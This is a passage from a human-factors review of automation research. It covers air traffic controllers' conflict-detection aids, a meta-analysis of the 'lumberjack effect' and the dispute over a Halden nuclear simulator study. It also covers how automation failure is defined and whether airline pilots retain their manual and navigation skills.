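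The resolving aid hardly lightened students' workload compared with the highlighting aid, though it was expected to. But Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students handled the ordinary conflicts, which the resolving aid cleared by itself and the highlighting aid left for them to judge. If students missed or misjudged some of the coloured pairs, the highlighting aid could have produced a worse overall result, even though students responded faster when it failed.

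### Taking over the search but not the decision

The comparison nearly isolates the effect of leaving the decision with the operator. Both aids took over the search for conflicts, and both groups had the same manual training, means of intervening and six failures. Students with the highlighting aid still had to project the flight paths and decide whether to act, whereas those with the resolving aid had to do so only if they suspected a failure.

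However, the resolving aid judged which pairs would conflict, selected a response and carried it out. Finding out which of these slowed the students would require a third aid that marked only the true conflicts and left the response to the student. If students using it were as slow as those with the resolving aid, the likely cause would be the lost practice in judging pairs.

The highlighting aid was also unusually easy to check. Its rule was simple, so a student who noticed two uncoloured aircraft converging at the same altitude could tell that it had failed without working out how close they would come. A student with the resolving aid had to work that out, because an unresolved pair might only come close to a conflict. Some of the 12 seconds may therefore reflect how visible the failure was rather than how well the student was following the traffic. A highlighting aid that used a complicated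 calculation to select pairs might be harder to check.

The students had less to decide than real controllers do. Every intervention produced the same 1,000-foot climb, so they chose whether to act but not how. A controller can also turn an aircraft, slow it down or send it lower, and has to consider how each option would affect the rest of the traffic.

Their manual skill was also fresh, because before the main task they had spent an hour judging 560 pairs of converging aircraft and then half an hour controlling traffic by hand. The study therefore cannot show whether either aid would preserve that skill over years of work. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not test whether the slower group knew less about the traffic.

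The task also paused every three minutes so that students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. The aircraft stayed on the screen during these pauses, and students could take as long as they liked. Only a fifth of the pauses came shortly before a failure, so a pause did not reveal that a failure was coming. But the pauses, which working controllers don't get, may have let both groups catch up on traffic they had neglected.

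Most importantly, no group did the main task without an aid. The experiment can therefore show which aid led to slower responses, but not whether students with the highlighting aid missed conflicts they would have caught without it.

### Working controllers and an imperfect aid

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) did include a condition without automated help, and their participants were experienced, fully qualified controllers. The researchers simulated *Free Flight*, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own headings, altitudes and speeds and be mainly responsible for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if two aircraft came too close.

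In one experiment, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when they used a reliable computer aid that detected conflicts. In another, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict when they worked by hand. Professional experience evidently does not prevent the kind of omission errors that Skitka found among students.

Metzger and Parasuraman's second result concerns one particular conflict, so it does not show how often an aid would cause a controller to miss a conflict in normal work. The effect might also be smaller among controllers who direct the traffic themselves. A controller who has told an aircraft to turn knows where it is going and why, but under Free Flight the pilot makes that choice, so the controller would have a less current understanding of the traffic to rely on when the aid failed.

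### How highlighting can hide a conflict

A highlighting aid leaves decisions about the marked pairs to the controller, but it can also determine which pairs the controller examines. Suppose it colours three of the 28 pairs on the screen. A controller who looks only at those three avoids most of the searching but will miss any conflict among the other 25. This is an omission error, and it can happen even if the controller judges every coloured pair correctly.

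The aid may fail to mark a conflicting pair because of a fault, or because the conflict falls outside its rule. The rule in the Australian simulation covered only aircraft at the same altitude, which was adequate because the simulated aircraft stayed level unless told to climb. In real traffic, an aircraft may climb through another's altitude, and the same rule would leave that pair unmarked until too late. Similarly, a tool that projects only current headings, as Conflict Alert did, cannot predict a conflict caused by a planned turn.

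A wider rule catches more conflicts but also marks more harmless pairs. The students' highlighting aid had a wide rule. If the conflicts and near-misses were the only converging pairs at the same altitude, the aid coloured 42 pairs, of which 24 (57 per cent) were real conflicts.

A comparison in Rein and colleagues' review suggests that a wide rule may be better. In a 2010 study by Rovira and Parasuraman, certified controllers used imperfect aids in simulated traffic. An aid that never gave a false alarm but missed a third of the conflicts improved their performance by only 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significant. An aid that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts improved it by 0.49. The comparison somewhat favours the second aid, which was right 75 per cent of the time overall, compared with 67 per cent for the first. Over months of use, controllers might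 also come to ignore an aid that often gives false alarms, as their complaints about Conflict Probe suggest.

Rein and colleagues also estimated how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies and found that the aid must be right about 65 per cent of the time, though the true threshold could plausibly lie anywhere between 39 and 72 per cent. Only two of the studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group, so there was little evidence for the lower end of the scale.

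An airline regulator could not simply apply this threshold to a highlighting aid, because the aid's reliability depends on what counts as a correct response. The aid in the Australian experiment marked 24 of 30 conflicts, so it was 80 per cent reliable. If each coloured near-miss counts as an error, it was right on 24 of 48 pairs, or 50 per cent. But the aid was only supposed to mark converging pairs, and by that standard it was right on 42 of the 48, or 88 per cent.

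Conflict Probe raised the same problem on a larger scale. Its score passed the threshold when Rein and colleagues credited it for all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had left unmarked, many of which no controller would have worried about, but fell below even the lowest plausible threshold when they gave it no credit for these pairs. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs belong in such a test.

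### Ways to check the aid

*Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools* (Bowden, Long and Loft, 2024) examines one possible remedy: giving operators a convenient way to check the automation when they choose to.

Controllers already have a tool that could serve this purpose, the *range and bearing line*, which is drawn on the radar screen and shows the distance and direction between two points. As *Range and Bearing Tool* explains, a controller can use it to measure how far each of two aircraft is from the point where their paths cross. In the earlier example, the lines would show 40 and 44 miles for the pair in conflict, and 40 and 48 miles for the pair that would pass safely. The controller would still judge whether the aircraft conflict, but from measured distances instead of estimates by eye.

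Such a tool should help most with false alarms, because the controller can already see which pair is coloured and can measure it to check whether it needs action. It should help less with omissions, because the controller has to suspect an unmarked pair before measuring it. The training in Skitka's cockpit experiments had the same weakness. The tool might still reduce omissions indirectly, if it saved the controller enough time on the marked pairs to scan the others.

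Another remedy is to keep highlighting conflicts even when a computer resolves them. In a simulation with 192 participants, some had both aids and others had only the resolving aid, which failed once. When the highlighting still worked, people with both aids noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower. If the computer fails to separate a pair of aircraft, the pair stays highlighted, which gives the controller a visible reason to look.

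This safeguard works only if the two aids fail independently. If both rely on the same wrong altitude reading, the computer will not resolve the conflict and the screen will not colour it. A designer who adds a second aid as a check therefore has to find out which data and calculations the two share.

### Predicting who will miss a failure

A system could also adjust the amount of automation to the controller's condition, for example by handing back some work when the controller is likely to overlook a failure. It would need a reliable warning sign, and Griffiths and her colleagues collected the students' ratings to look for one.

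*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) reports an earlier experiment with only the resolving aid, in which trust looked like a promising predictor of how people would respond when the aid failed. Among people whose trust was average or higher, those who came to trust the aid more than they usually did were then slower to respond to its failures. Workload made no difference.

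The 2025 experiment did not confirm this. Across both aids, students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust was higher than usual, although trust had no significant effect among students with the same resolving aid as before. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have reflected students learning to predict when the aid would work. A system that reduced automation whenever trust rose could therefore do so at the wrong time.

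In the 2025 results, workload and fatigue were better signs of whether a student would catch a missed conflict. The odds of catching one fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that workload rose above the student's usual level on a ten-point scale. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. The researchers found no evidence that these relationships differed between the aids.

Controllers most need relief when they are busy, and a resolving aid can take over some of the work. But a busy controller is less likely to catch the aid's failures, and the experiment suggests that someone who does catch one will respond more slowly than they would with a highlighting aid. Switching to the highlighting aid would give an overloaded controller more pairs to judge. It might be better for the system to change something else, for example by sending some of the aircraft to a colleague.

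Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, tested how well people could judge conflicts by hand, then had them supervise an aid that partly or fully handled the task. People with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately when the aid failed. This supports Bainbridge's argument that the person who takes over needs the skill that automation leaves unused, but the study compared people with different abilities and did not follow anyone as their skill declined.

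In the 2025 experiment, about 85 per cent of the variation in response times was between failures handled by the same student, not between students, so it had nothing to do with differences in manual skill. An air traffic service that selected only people who were good at judging conflicts would still have controllers who caught one failure quickly and the next one late.

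## Eighteen experiments and a nuclear control room

Experiments on how much to automate often give conflicting results. In some, people cope more slowly with an aid's failure when the aid had been doing more, while in others this makes no difference or even helps. Many of the experiments had only about a dozen people in each group, so chance could explain some of the conflict. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, can show whether there is an overall pattern.

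In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation helps more in routine work and hurts more when it fails. Six years later, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended their conclusions against a study of nuclear operators that seemed to contradict them.

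### Turning experiments into ranks

The 18 experiments measured different things, such as how quickly people found a fault or how accurately they chose a target. Meta-analysts usually convert such results to a common measure of effect size, but few of the original reports gave the figures needed, so Onnasch's team used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at 0, and again by how well people performed. Conditions with no statistically significant difference in performance shared a performance rank.

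In the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and his colleagues, for example, the unaided students did worst in routine work, those with the most automated aid did best, and the other two groups tied.

| Condition | Rank by automation | Rank by routine performance |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis and recommendation | 2 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and execution | 3 | 4 |

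The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they match exactly. Four conditions make six pairs. In five of these pairs, the more automated condition also had the better performance. In none did it have the worse performance, and one pair was tied. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by a figure that allows for ties:

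τ = (5 − 0) ÷ √(6 × 5) = 0.91

The 6 is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and the 5 is the number that differ in performance. The result matches the coefficient in the meta-analysis. The team calculated one such coefficient for each outcome in each experiment, then averaged them across experiments.

Ranking the results discards the size of every effect. Manzey and his colleagues found only weak evidence that the most automated aid harmed the capsule students' later manual work, yet the meta-analysis gives the same experiment a coefficient of −0.82 for return-to-manual performance. The formula produces that value for three aids if the most automated one ranks last and the other two tie. A coefficient near −1 therefore means that the order was consistent, but the loss may have been small.

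### The pooled results

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Probability of so strong a result by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Below 0.1% |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 3% |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5% |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 11% |

Strong evidence links more automation to better routine performance. More automation was also associated with worse performance after the aid failed and poorer situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Every experiment that measured performance both in routine work and after a failure had a higher coefficient for routine work, except Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, where both coefficients were zero.

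The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit. The probabilities in the table count only results in the direction that the team had predicted. Also counting equally strong results in the opposite direction would double them, to about 6 per cent for return-to-manual performance and 10 per cent for situation awareness. The workload figure corrects an apparent error in the meta-analysis, which gives about 6 per cent although its test statistic corresponds to 11 per cent.

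"Situation awareness" also covered more than people's knowledge of the situation. Some experiments tested that knowledge directly, with questions or questionnaires. In others, the team took omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, though someone can know the state of a system and still follow bad advice. Where the team inferred poor awareness from errors, that finding can't also explain why the errors happened.

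Before this meta-analysis, some researchers had recommended a medium level of automation as the best compromise. Onnasch's team found no support for this. As far as they could tell, each increase in automation brought some benefit in routine work and some extra risk when the automation broke down. An airline would still need to know whether that risk meant a delay of one second or one minute, which can't be determined from ranks.

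### A boundary between analysis and action

The team also looked for a point at which the harm becomes much worse. Six of the experiments compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. In these six, the average coefficient was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 across all the experiments. The team concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once an aid selects actions for them.

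Their explanation draws on the *generation effect*, a finding from memory research that people remember something better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. A doctor who chooses a treatment has to think about the patient's condition, which leaves her better prepared to carry on if the screen goes blank. The team therefore advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep operators involved in selecting and carrying out actions.

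However, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance at all. Their coefficients were −0.82 and −1, which average about −0.9. Both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both as well as on the meta-analysis. (The six coefficients for routine performance average 0.74, not the published 0.68, but this makes little difference to the argument.)

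One of the two is the capsule experiment, where the harm did not appear at the proposed boundary. That boundary separates the students who received only a diagnosis from those who received a recommendation, yet both groups coped well when they returned to manual work. Only the students whose aid had also carried out the actions did slightly worse. If the experiment had a critical step, it lay between selecting an action and implementing it.

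The two experiments also affect the broader result. The average coefficient for return-to-manual performance in the other seven is −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

The boundary between diagnosis and recommendation has better support when the aid keeps working but gives wrong advice. In the icing, air-defence and battlefield experiments, wrong information did more harm when it came as a recommendation. The −0.90 excludes those results because the team used that measure only for complete breakdowns. Designers therefore have reason to worry about the boundary when an aid might mislead a hurried operator, but there is little support for using it to predict what happens when the aid stops working.

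### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, usually after a few hours of training. Professionals know their equipment far better and have strong habits of checking it, so they might respond differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of a whole plant. Their data came from a 2002 experiment run for a different purpose at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway.

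Nuclear operators do much of their work by following written procedures step by step. The experiment put these procedures on a computer that could do some of the work of following them. Eight crews of three worked under four conditions, one manual and three increasingly automated.

Each session began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, each controlling a larger relief valve, and checked that every relief valve had closed. In every session, one relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the plant was not in the state required for the next step. The crew could solve the problem by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line. Later in the session, a disturbance and then an automatic shutdown of the reactor brought the relief system into use again, and each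 time the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant.

The crews' response times, performance and workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported more difficulty working with the automation, and more trouble with being "out of the loop", when it did more.

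Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. Wickens and colleagues welcomed a test with professionals but gave five reasons to think this one did not support such a strong conclusion.

### The argument over the test

Their first reason was that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose an aid or receive wrong information from it, whereas in the simulator a valve stuck while the computerised procedures worked as designed. An aid that keeps working during a plant fault could well help the crew manage the fault better.

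Jamieson and Skraaning regard the distinction as artificial, since a crew whose automated procedure has stopped must take over whatever the reason. But a table in their 2018 presentation of four Halden studies, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists this experiment's performance result under routine work and leaves the return-to-manual column blank. This counts against their view, because they evidently once classed the stuck valve as a task that crews performed with a working aid.

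According to the 2020 article, the study also had no measure of routine performance, and this gap is harder to dismiss. The experiment could therefore show only one side of the trade-off, the loss during failures, and not the gain in ordinary work. If the automation brought no such gain, the lack of a loss would be less surprising.

The two camps also disagree about how to measure situation awareness. In the usual test, developed by Mica Endsley, researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators about the current state. Jamieson and Skraaning instead asked operators after each session how important various readings had been, and scored their answers by whether they agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

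Freezing a simulation to test operators interrupts their work. The Halden researchers had earlier found that a measure based on eye movements agreed moderately well with a freezing test, and they designed the questionnaire to capture some of the same information more easily. But the questionnaire may not agree with a freezing test as well as the eye-movement measure did. The result is reasonable evidence that crews with more automation had a better idea of which readings mattered, but weak evidence that they knew more about what the plant was doing when the valve stuck.

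Eight crews is also a very small sample. A study of this size comparing two conditions has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, a little more than one standard deviation of the differences within crews. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and still found no effect on response time or performance. With the extra data, they put the chance of detecting an effect at 94 per cent. That answers much of the objection, but the figure depends on the size of effect they were looking for, and they could still have missed a small one.

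Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight because they fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators may just have disliked an unfamiliar system. Both readings are possible. Experienced operators may sense that they would struggle in a worse emergency than the one they faced. But feelings about an aid are not a reliable guide to performance, since the pilots who preferred the helicopter display were misled by it.

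The nuclear study tested only part of the lumberjack effect, so it does not refute the effect. It did find that a crew using highly automated procedures can handle a fault in the plant about as well as a crew working by hand, which is useful for designers to know.

### What counts as a failure

The disagreement over the valve led to a wider one about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only cases where an aid breaks down or gives wrong output because of a fault in the aid itself. The broad definition covers anything the aid does that the operator did not expect, which would include cases where it is working perfectly and the operator has misunderstood it.

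They looked at aviation accidents and incidents that the narrow definition handles badly, and sorted failures into three kinds:

- An *elementary failure* is confined to the automation itself, such as a loss of power or a programming error that stops one function.
- A *systemic failure* arises from the automation's connections to other things. In the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a faulty sensor led an automatic system to act at the wrong time.
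- A *human-automation interaction breakdown* comes from a poor fit between the design and the people using it, as when the automation enters a mode that the crew can't see.

Most laboratory experiments use elementary failures, in which the aid misses an event and the participant can't find out why. Failures also tend to occur at random, so participants can't learn when to expect them, as working operators often can. A controller may know that a conflict detector is unreliable when aircraft are climbing, and watch those aircraft more closely. Laboratory results could therefore exaggerate how often familiar weaknesses surprise professionals. They could also understate the danger of systemic failures, in which a bad sensor may feed false data to both the automation and the instruments the crew would use to check it.

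Fifteen commentaries responded to the article. Some wanted to widen the definition further. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a system of people and machines, while Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the problems the concept faces as the boundaries of that system expand. Others wanted a different classification. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed one based on the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes what the display conveys, because an aircraft can get into danger while its automation performs as designed.

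Endsley also revisited the case of the stuck valve. She sided with Skraaning and Jamieson on what counts as a failure, accepting that their stuck valve represented many real failures, but agreed with the other four criticisms. She added that crews who had seen one valve stick would hardly be surprised by the next. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that crews did not find the solution automatically. Some discovered the block valve early, others tried something else first, and some never solved the problem.

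Endsley argues more generally that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability. It doesn't mean that every highly automated system will do worse in every failure, so a few studies that find no effect cannot overturn it. From a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, she classes 58 per cent as cases in which crews were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These were trained crews in real aircraft, so the problem exists outside the laboratory.

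A list of accidents, however, can't show that more automation makes such cases more likely. Showing that would require knowing how many flights used each degree of automation and how many failures the crews handled without an accident. Supporters who call the effect probabilistic still need to state how large it is and where it applies, because otherwise no negative result could count against it.

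### How much is known about professionals

Before the nuclear study came out, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, picked out the four of the 18 experiments whose participants were not students. The table below gives the coefficients for these four and for the two Halden experiments on automated procedures, as Jamieson and Skraaning list them. A zero means the researchers found no significant difference, and a dash means the table gives no value.

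| Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning routes for drones | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising several drones | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in icing | 1 | – | – |
| Nuclear staff, first experiment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear crews, stuck valve | 0 | – | 1 |

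Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. The table supports this, though there is hardly more evidence against the effect. Only two of the six have a value for return-to-manual performance. One of these, the first nuclear experiment, took place in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that its participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, and that they worked alone instead of in crews.

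The air traffic controllers did better by hand than with an inaccurate aid, but the coefficient is zero because the difference was not significant. Endsley gives a probability of 14 per cent that it arose by chance. The two drone studies were even smaller, with six participants in one and three for each degree of automation in the other.

In the first nuclear experiment, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures and were no worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether the automation was below the point at which it starts to make people worse at handling failures. Onnasch's team had allowed for this possibility, drawing a curve on which performance during failures stays flat up to a fairly high degree of automation and then falls. Designers would like to find that point, because automation below it improves routine work without this drawback.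 But no one can yet say where it lies for a new system, and if researchers locate it only after seeing the results, they can use it to explain any outcome.

Newer experiments with professionals have not filled the gap. The most relevant is the 2022 helicopter study by Friesen and colleagues, which supports the idea of a boundary at action selection. But it tested only eight pilots, and its program gave poor advice rather than breaking down. The Halden researchers have begun testing how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. To test the lumberjack effect, they would also have to vary the degree of automation and measure performance before and after the aid fails.

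### Whether work comes apart into stages

All of these studies assume that a researcher can change how much of one stage is automated without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", after the lists that engineers have drawn up since the 1950s to divide tasks between people and machines. Such lists treat a machine as a substitute for a person in one part of a job. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the job, so that people have to adapt their skills and routines, and that no calculation of who does what can capture this.

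Automating one stage of a task can change another stage that remains manual. Suppose a hospital installs the bedside alarm on every bed. The doctor no longer needs to visit each patient to read the blood pressure, so the hospital gives her twice as many patients. On her old rounds, she also noticed who was pale, who was in pain and who had stopped eating. Now she mostly sees patients after an alarm, when she already suspects a blood pressure problem. A designer using the four-stage framework would record a change in information acquisition and mark the diagnosis as "manual" both before and after, even though the doctor now makes it with different information, in less time and with a suggestion already in her mind.

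If that is right, the question of whether an aid should stop at monitoring or go on to assessment is badly posed, because a machine that takes over monitoring does not leave the operator with a fixed amount of judgement.

One of the Halden studies gives this objection some empirical support. In 1998, three experts classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They counted the actions of controllers, safety systems and automatic programs, added up how long each was active, and subtracted the times when operators had to step in. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any ranking of the scenarios. Six scenarios are not many, and someone might still find a better formula. But a working power station may lack the clear degree of automation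 that an experimenter builds into a laboratory task.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe attempts to use levels in practice. Several airlines wrote policies that divided their aircraft's automation into a simple series of levels. They abandoned this approach when they found that pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer in ways that don't fit any such series. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present had found levels of automation useful, and nobody had.

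Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, an engineer who shared many of their doubts about the evidence but wanted to refine the levels rather than abandon them, partly because designers had nothing better. They think decades of unreliable predictions suggest that the concepts are at fault and that more detail will not help. They also think the framework narrows designers' imagination by leading them to ask how much to automate. Designers of a highly automated plant may need to know whether the crew should deal with one automatic agent or many, or who in the crew should communicate with the automation.

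The airlines' experience is stronger evidence against a single scale of automation than against the 2000 framework, which gives each stage its own level because one scale can't cover them all. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this reply. They expect that if every aircraft function gets its own scale, and the settings change with each phase of flight, the framework will describe each situation separately without predicting anything about the next one.

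Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the "abracadabra" charge in 2008, calling it a caricature and pointing to factual and conceptual errors in the critics' account of their framework. They also argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which the critics had dismissed as folk concepts, are useful for understanding and predicting performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) states that their reply thoroughly debunked the criticism of situation awareness.

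They have a good defence against the charge of naive substitution, because their framework already requires designers to revise their first choice of level after working out how it would affect the operator. Someone who thought a machine could replace one part of a job without affecting the others would have no reason to include that step. In the hospital, a designer who followed it properly would ask how the alarm affected the doctor's rounds.

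But the designer then has to predict the answer, and the dispute over the nuclear study is about whether anyone can. Even if situation awareness is a meaningful concept, it does not follow that adding a recommendation will reduce it in a particular control room. The framework is easier to defend as a list of things to check than as a way to make predictions. It can prompt a hospital to compare a diagnostic display with one that also recommends treatment, but the hospital would have to test both with its own staff.

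The timing of that comparison also matters. An experimenter who tests two displays in one afternoon can keep everything else the same, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the changes that Dekker and Woods have in mind. The doctor's rounds, number of patients and checking habits would change over months. To find out how an aid affects her judgement, the hospital would have to test her again after months of working with it, including on some cases without the aid.

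## Pilots' manual and planning skills

An operator may do badly without an aid because the aid was doing the work until a moment ago and she doesn't know what is going on, or because she has lost the skill, even if she knows exactly what is going on. A better display or an earlier warning could help with the first problem, but only practice or retraining helps with the second. Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours and used freshly trained participants, so they mainly concern the first minutes after a failure. To find out what ability remains after long use of an aid, researchers have to compare people over weeks, months or careers.

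Accidents rarely separate manual skills from planning skills. In 2009, the airspeed sensors failed on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot shut off, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review of automation, the official accident report stressed that the failure surprised the crew and that they probably never understood it. The accident report also raised concerns about manual flying skills, but nobody can test whether a crew with more practice would have prevented the crash.

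### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 airline pilots. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft from one point to the next. The experimenters removed different kinds of automation in turn to test different skills.

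To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots fly parts of an arrival and landing without the autopilot, sometimes with the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls, and sometimes with only the basic instruments. The pilots mostly flew well. On the arrival, they strayed off course on one of 96 hand-flown assignments, and they missed more speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot, but not significantly more. They had the most trouble when they had to break off the landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

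To test navigation, the experimenters took away the flight management computer, so pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All but one of the 16 pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it. They had more trouble later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

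Finally, the experimenters made instruments fail without warning, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced the fault.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
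| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but worse at investigating it. When the altimeter or the heading indicator failed, they had a correct instrument elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third did not look at it. When the airspeed indication failed, as it had on the Air France flight, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such puzzles in their airline's training did no better.

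In *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (Inside Science, 2014), a news article about the study, Casner compares hand-flying to tying shoes or riding a bicycle. He argues that people tend to keep such skills once they have learned them well, whereas troubleshooting requires stopping to think and fades without practice.

The pilots' navigation may have been weaker because they had neglected it more, not because mental skills fade faster. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none ever practised navigating by radio beacon. Two findings nevertheless favour Casner's explanation that mental skills fade faster. Only two pilots ever practised without the flight director, yet most flew adequately without it. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner's team took as its starting point, people learned to fly on instruments and then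 stopped for four months. They kept their control of the aircraft much better than their memory of procedures, although they had practised neither during the break.

Casner's team could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because it had no record of how well they navigated before they moved to automated aircraft. To look for a reason why some did worse than others, an experimenter asked each pilot about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76).

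Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their navigation skills by following what the computer does, and that those who let their thoughts drift lose this practice. If so, how operators supervise an aid affects what they can do without it years later. But the correlation could also reflect distraction during the session, since a distracted pilot could make the same errors with all of his skills intact.

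### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reached a less reassuring conclusion about hand-flying in *Flying the Needles*. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. The sample included captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul routes. The long-haul pilots flew less precisely. How much a pilot had flown recently predicted precision better than total experience or years since flight school.

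An earlier experiment gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from one airline. On approach, a needle shows how far the aircraft is from the ideal path, and licensing rules allow a deviation of no more than one dot on its scale.

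| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Exceeded the licensing limit | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large as the first officers', both sideways and vertically. The captains had over four times as much experience, but had landed an aircraft only about a fifth as often in the past month. They were also 20 years older and flew the Airbus A340, which is much heavier than the first officers' A320. The later study helps address the difference in age and rank because it included captains and first officers on both kinds of route, but it does not rule out an effect of the aircraft type.

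These results are compatible with Casner's, partly because the two teams set different standards. Casner's team counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck's recorded every deviation and so could detect smaller losses of precision. Casner's team also had no comparison group of well-practised short-haul pilots. Its finding that hand-flying was "mostly intact" means that pilots rarely made serious errors, not that they flew as well as they could have with more practice. Even in Haslbeck's experiment, 20 of the 27 long-haul captains stayed within the limits.

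Casner's pilots volunteered, whereas an airline scheduled nearly all of Haslbeck's to take part as a normal duty. Haslbeck and colleagues insisted on this because they thought volunteers for a test of hand-flying tend to be unusually good at it.

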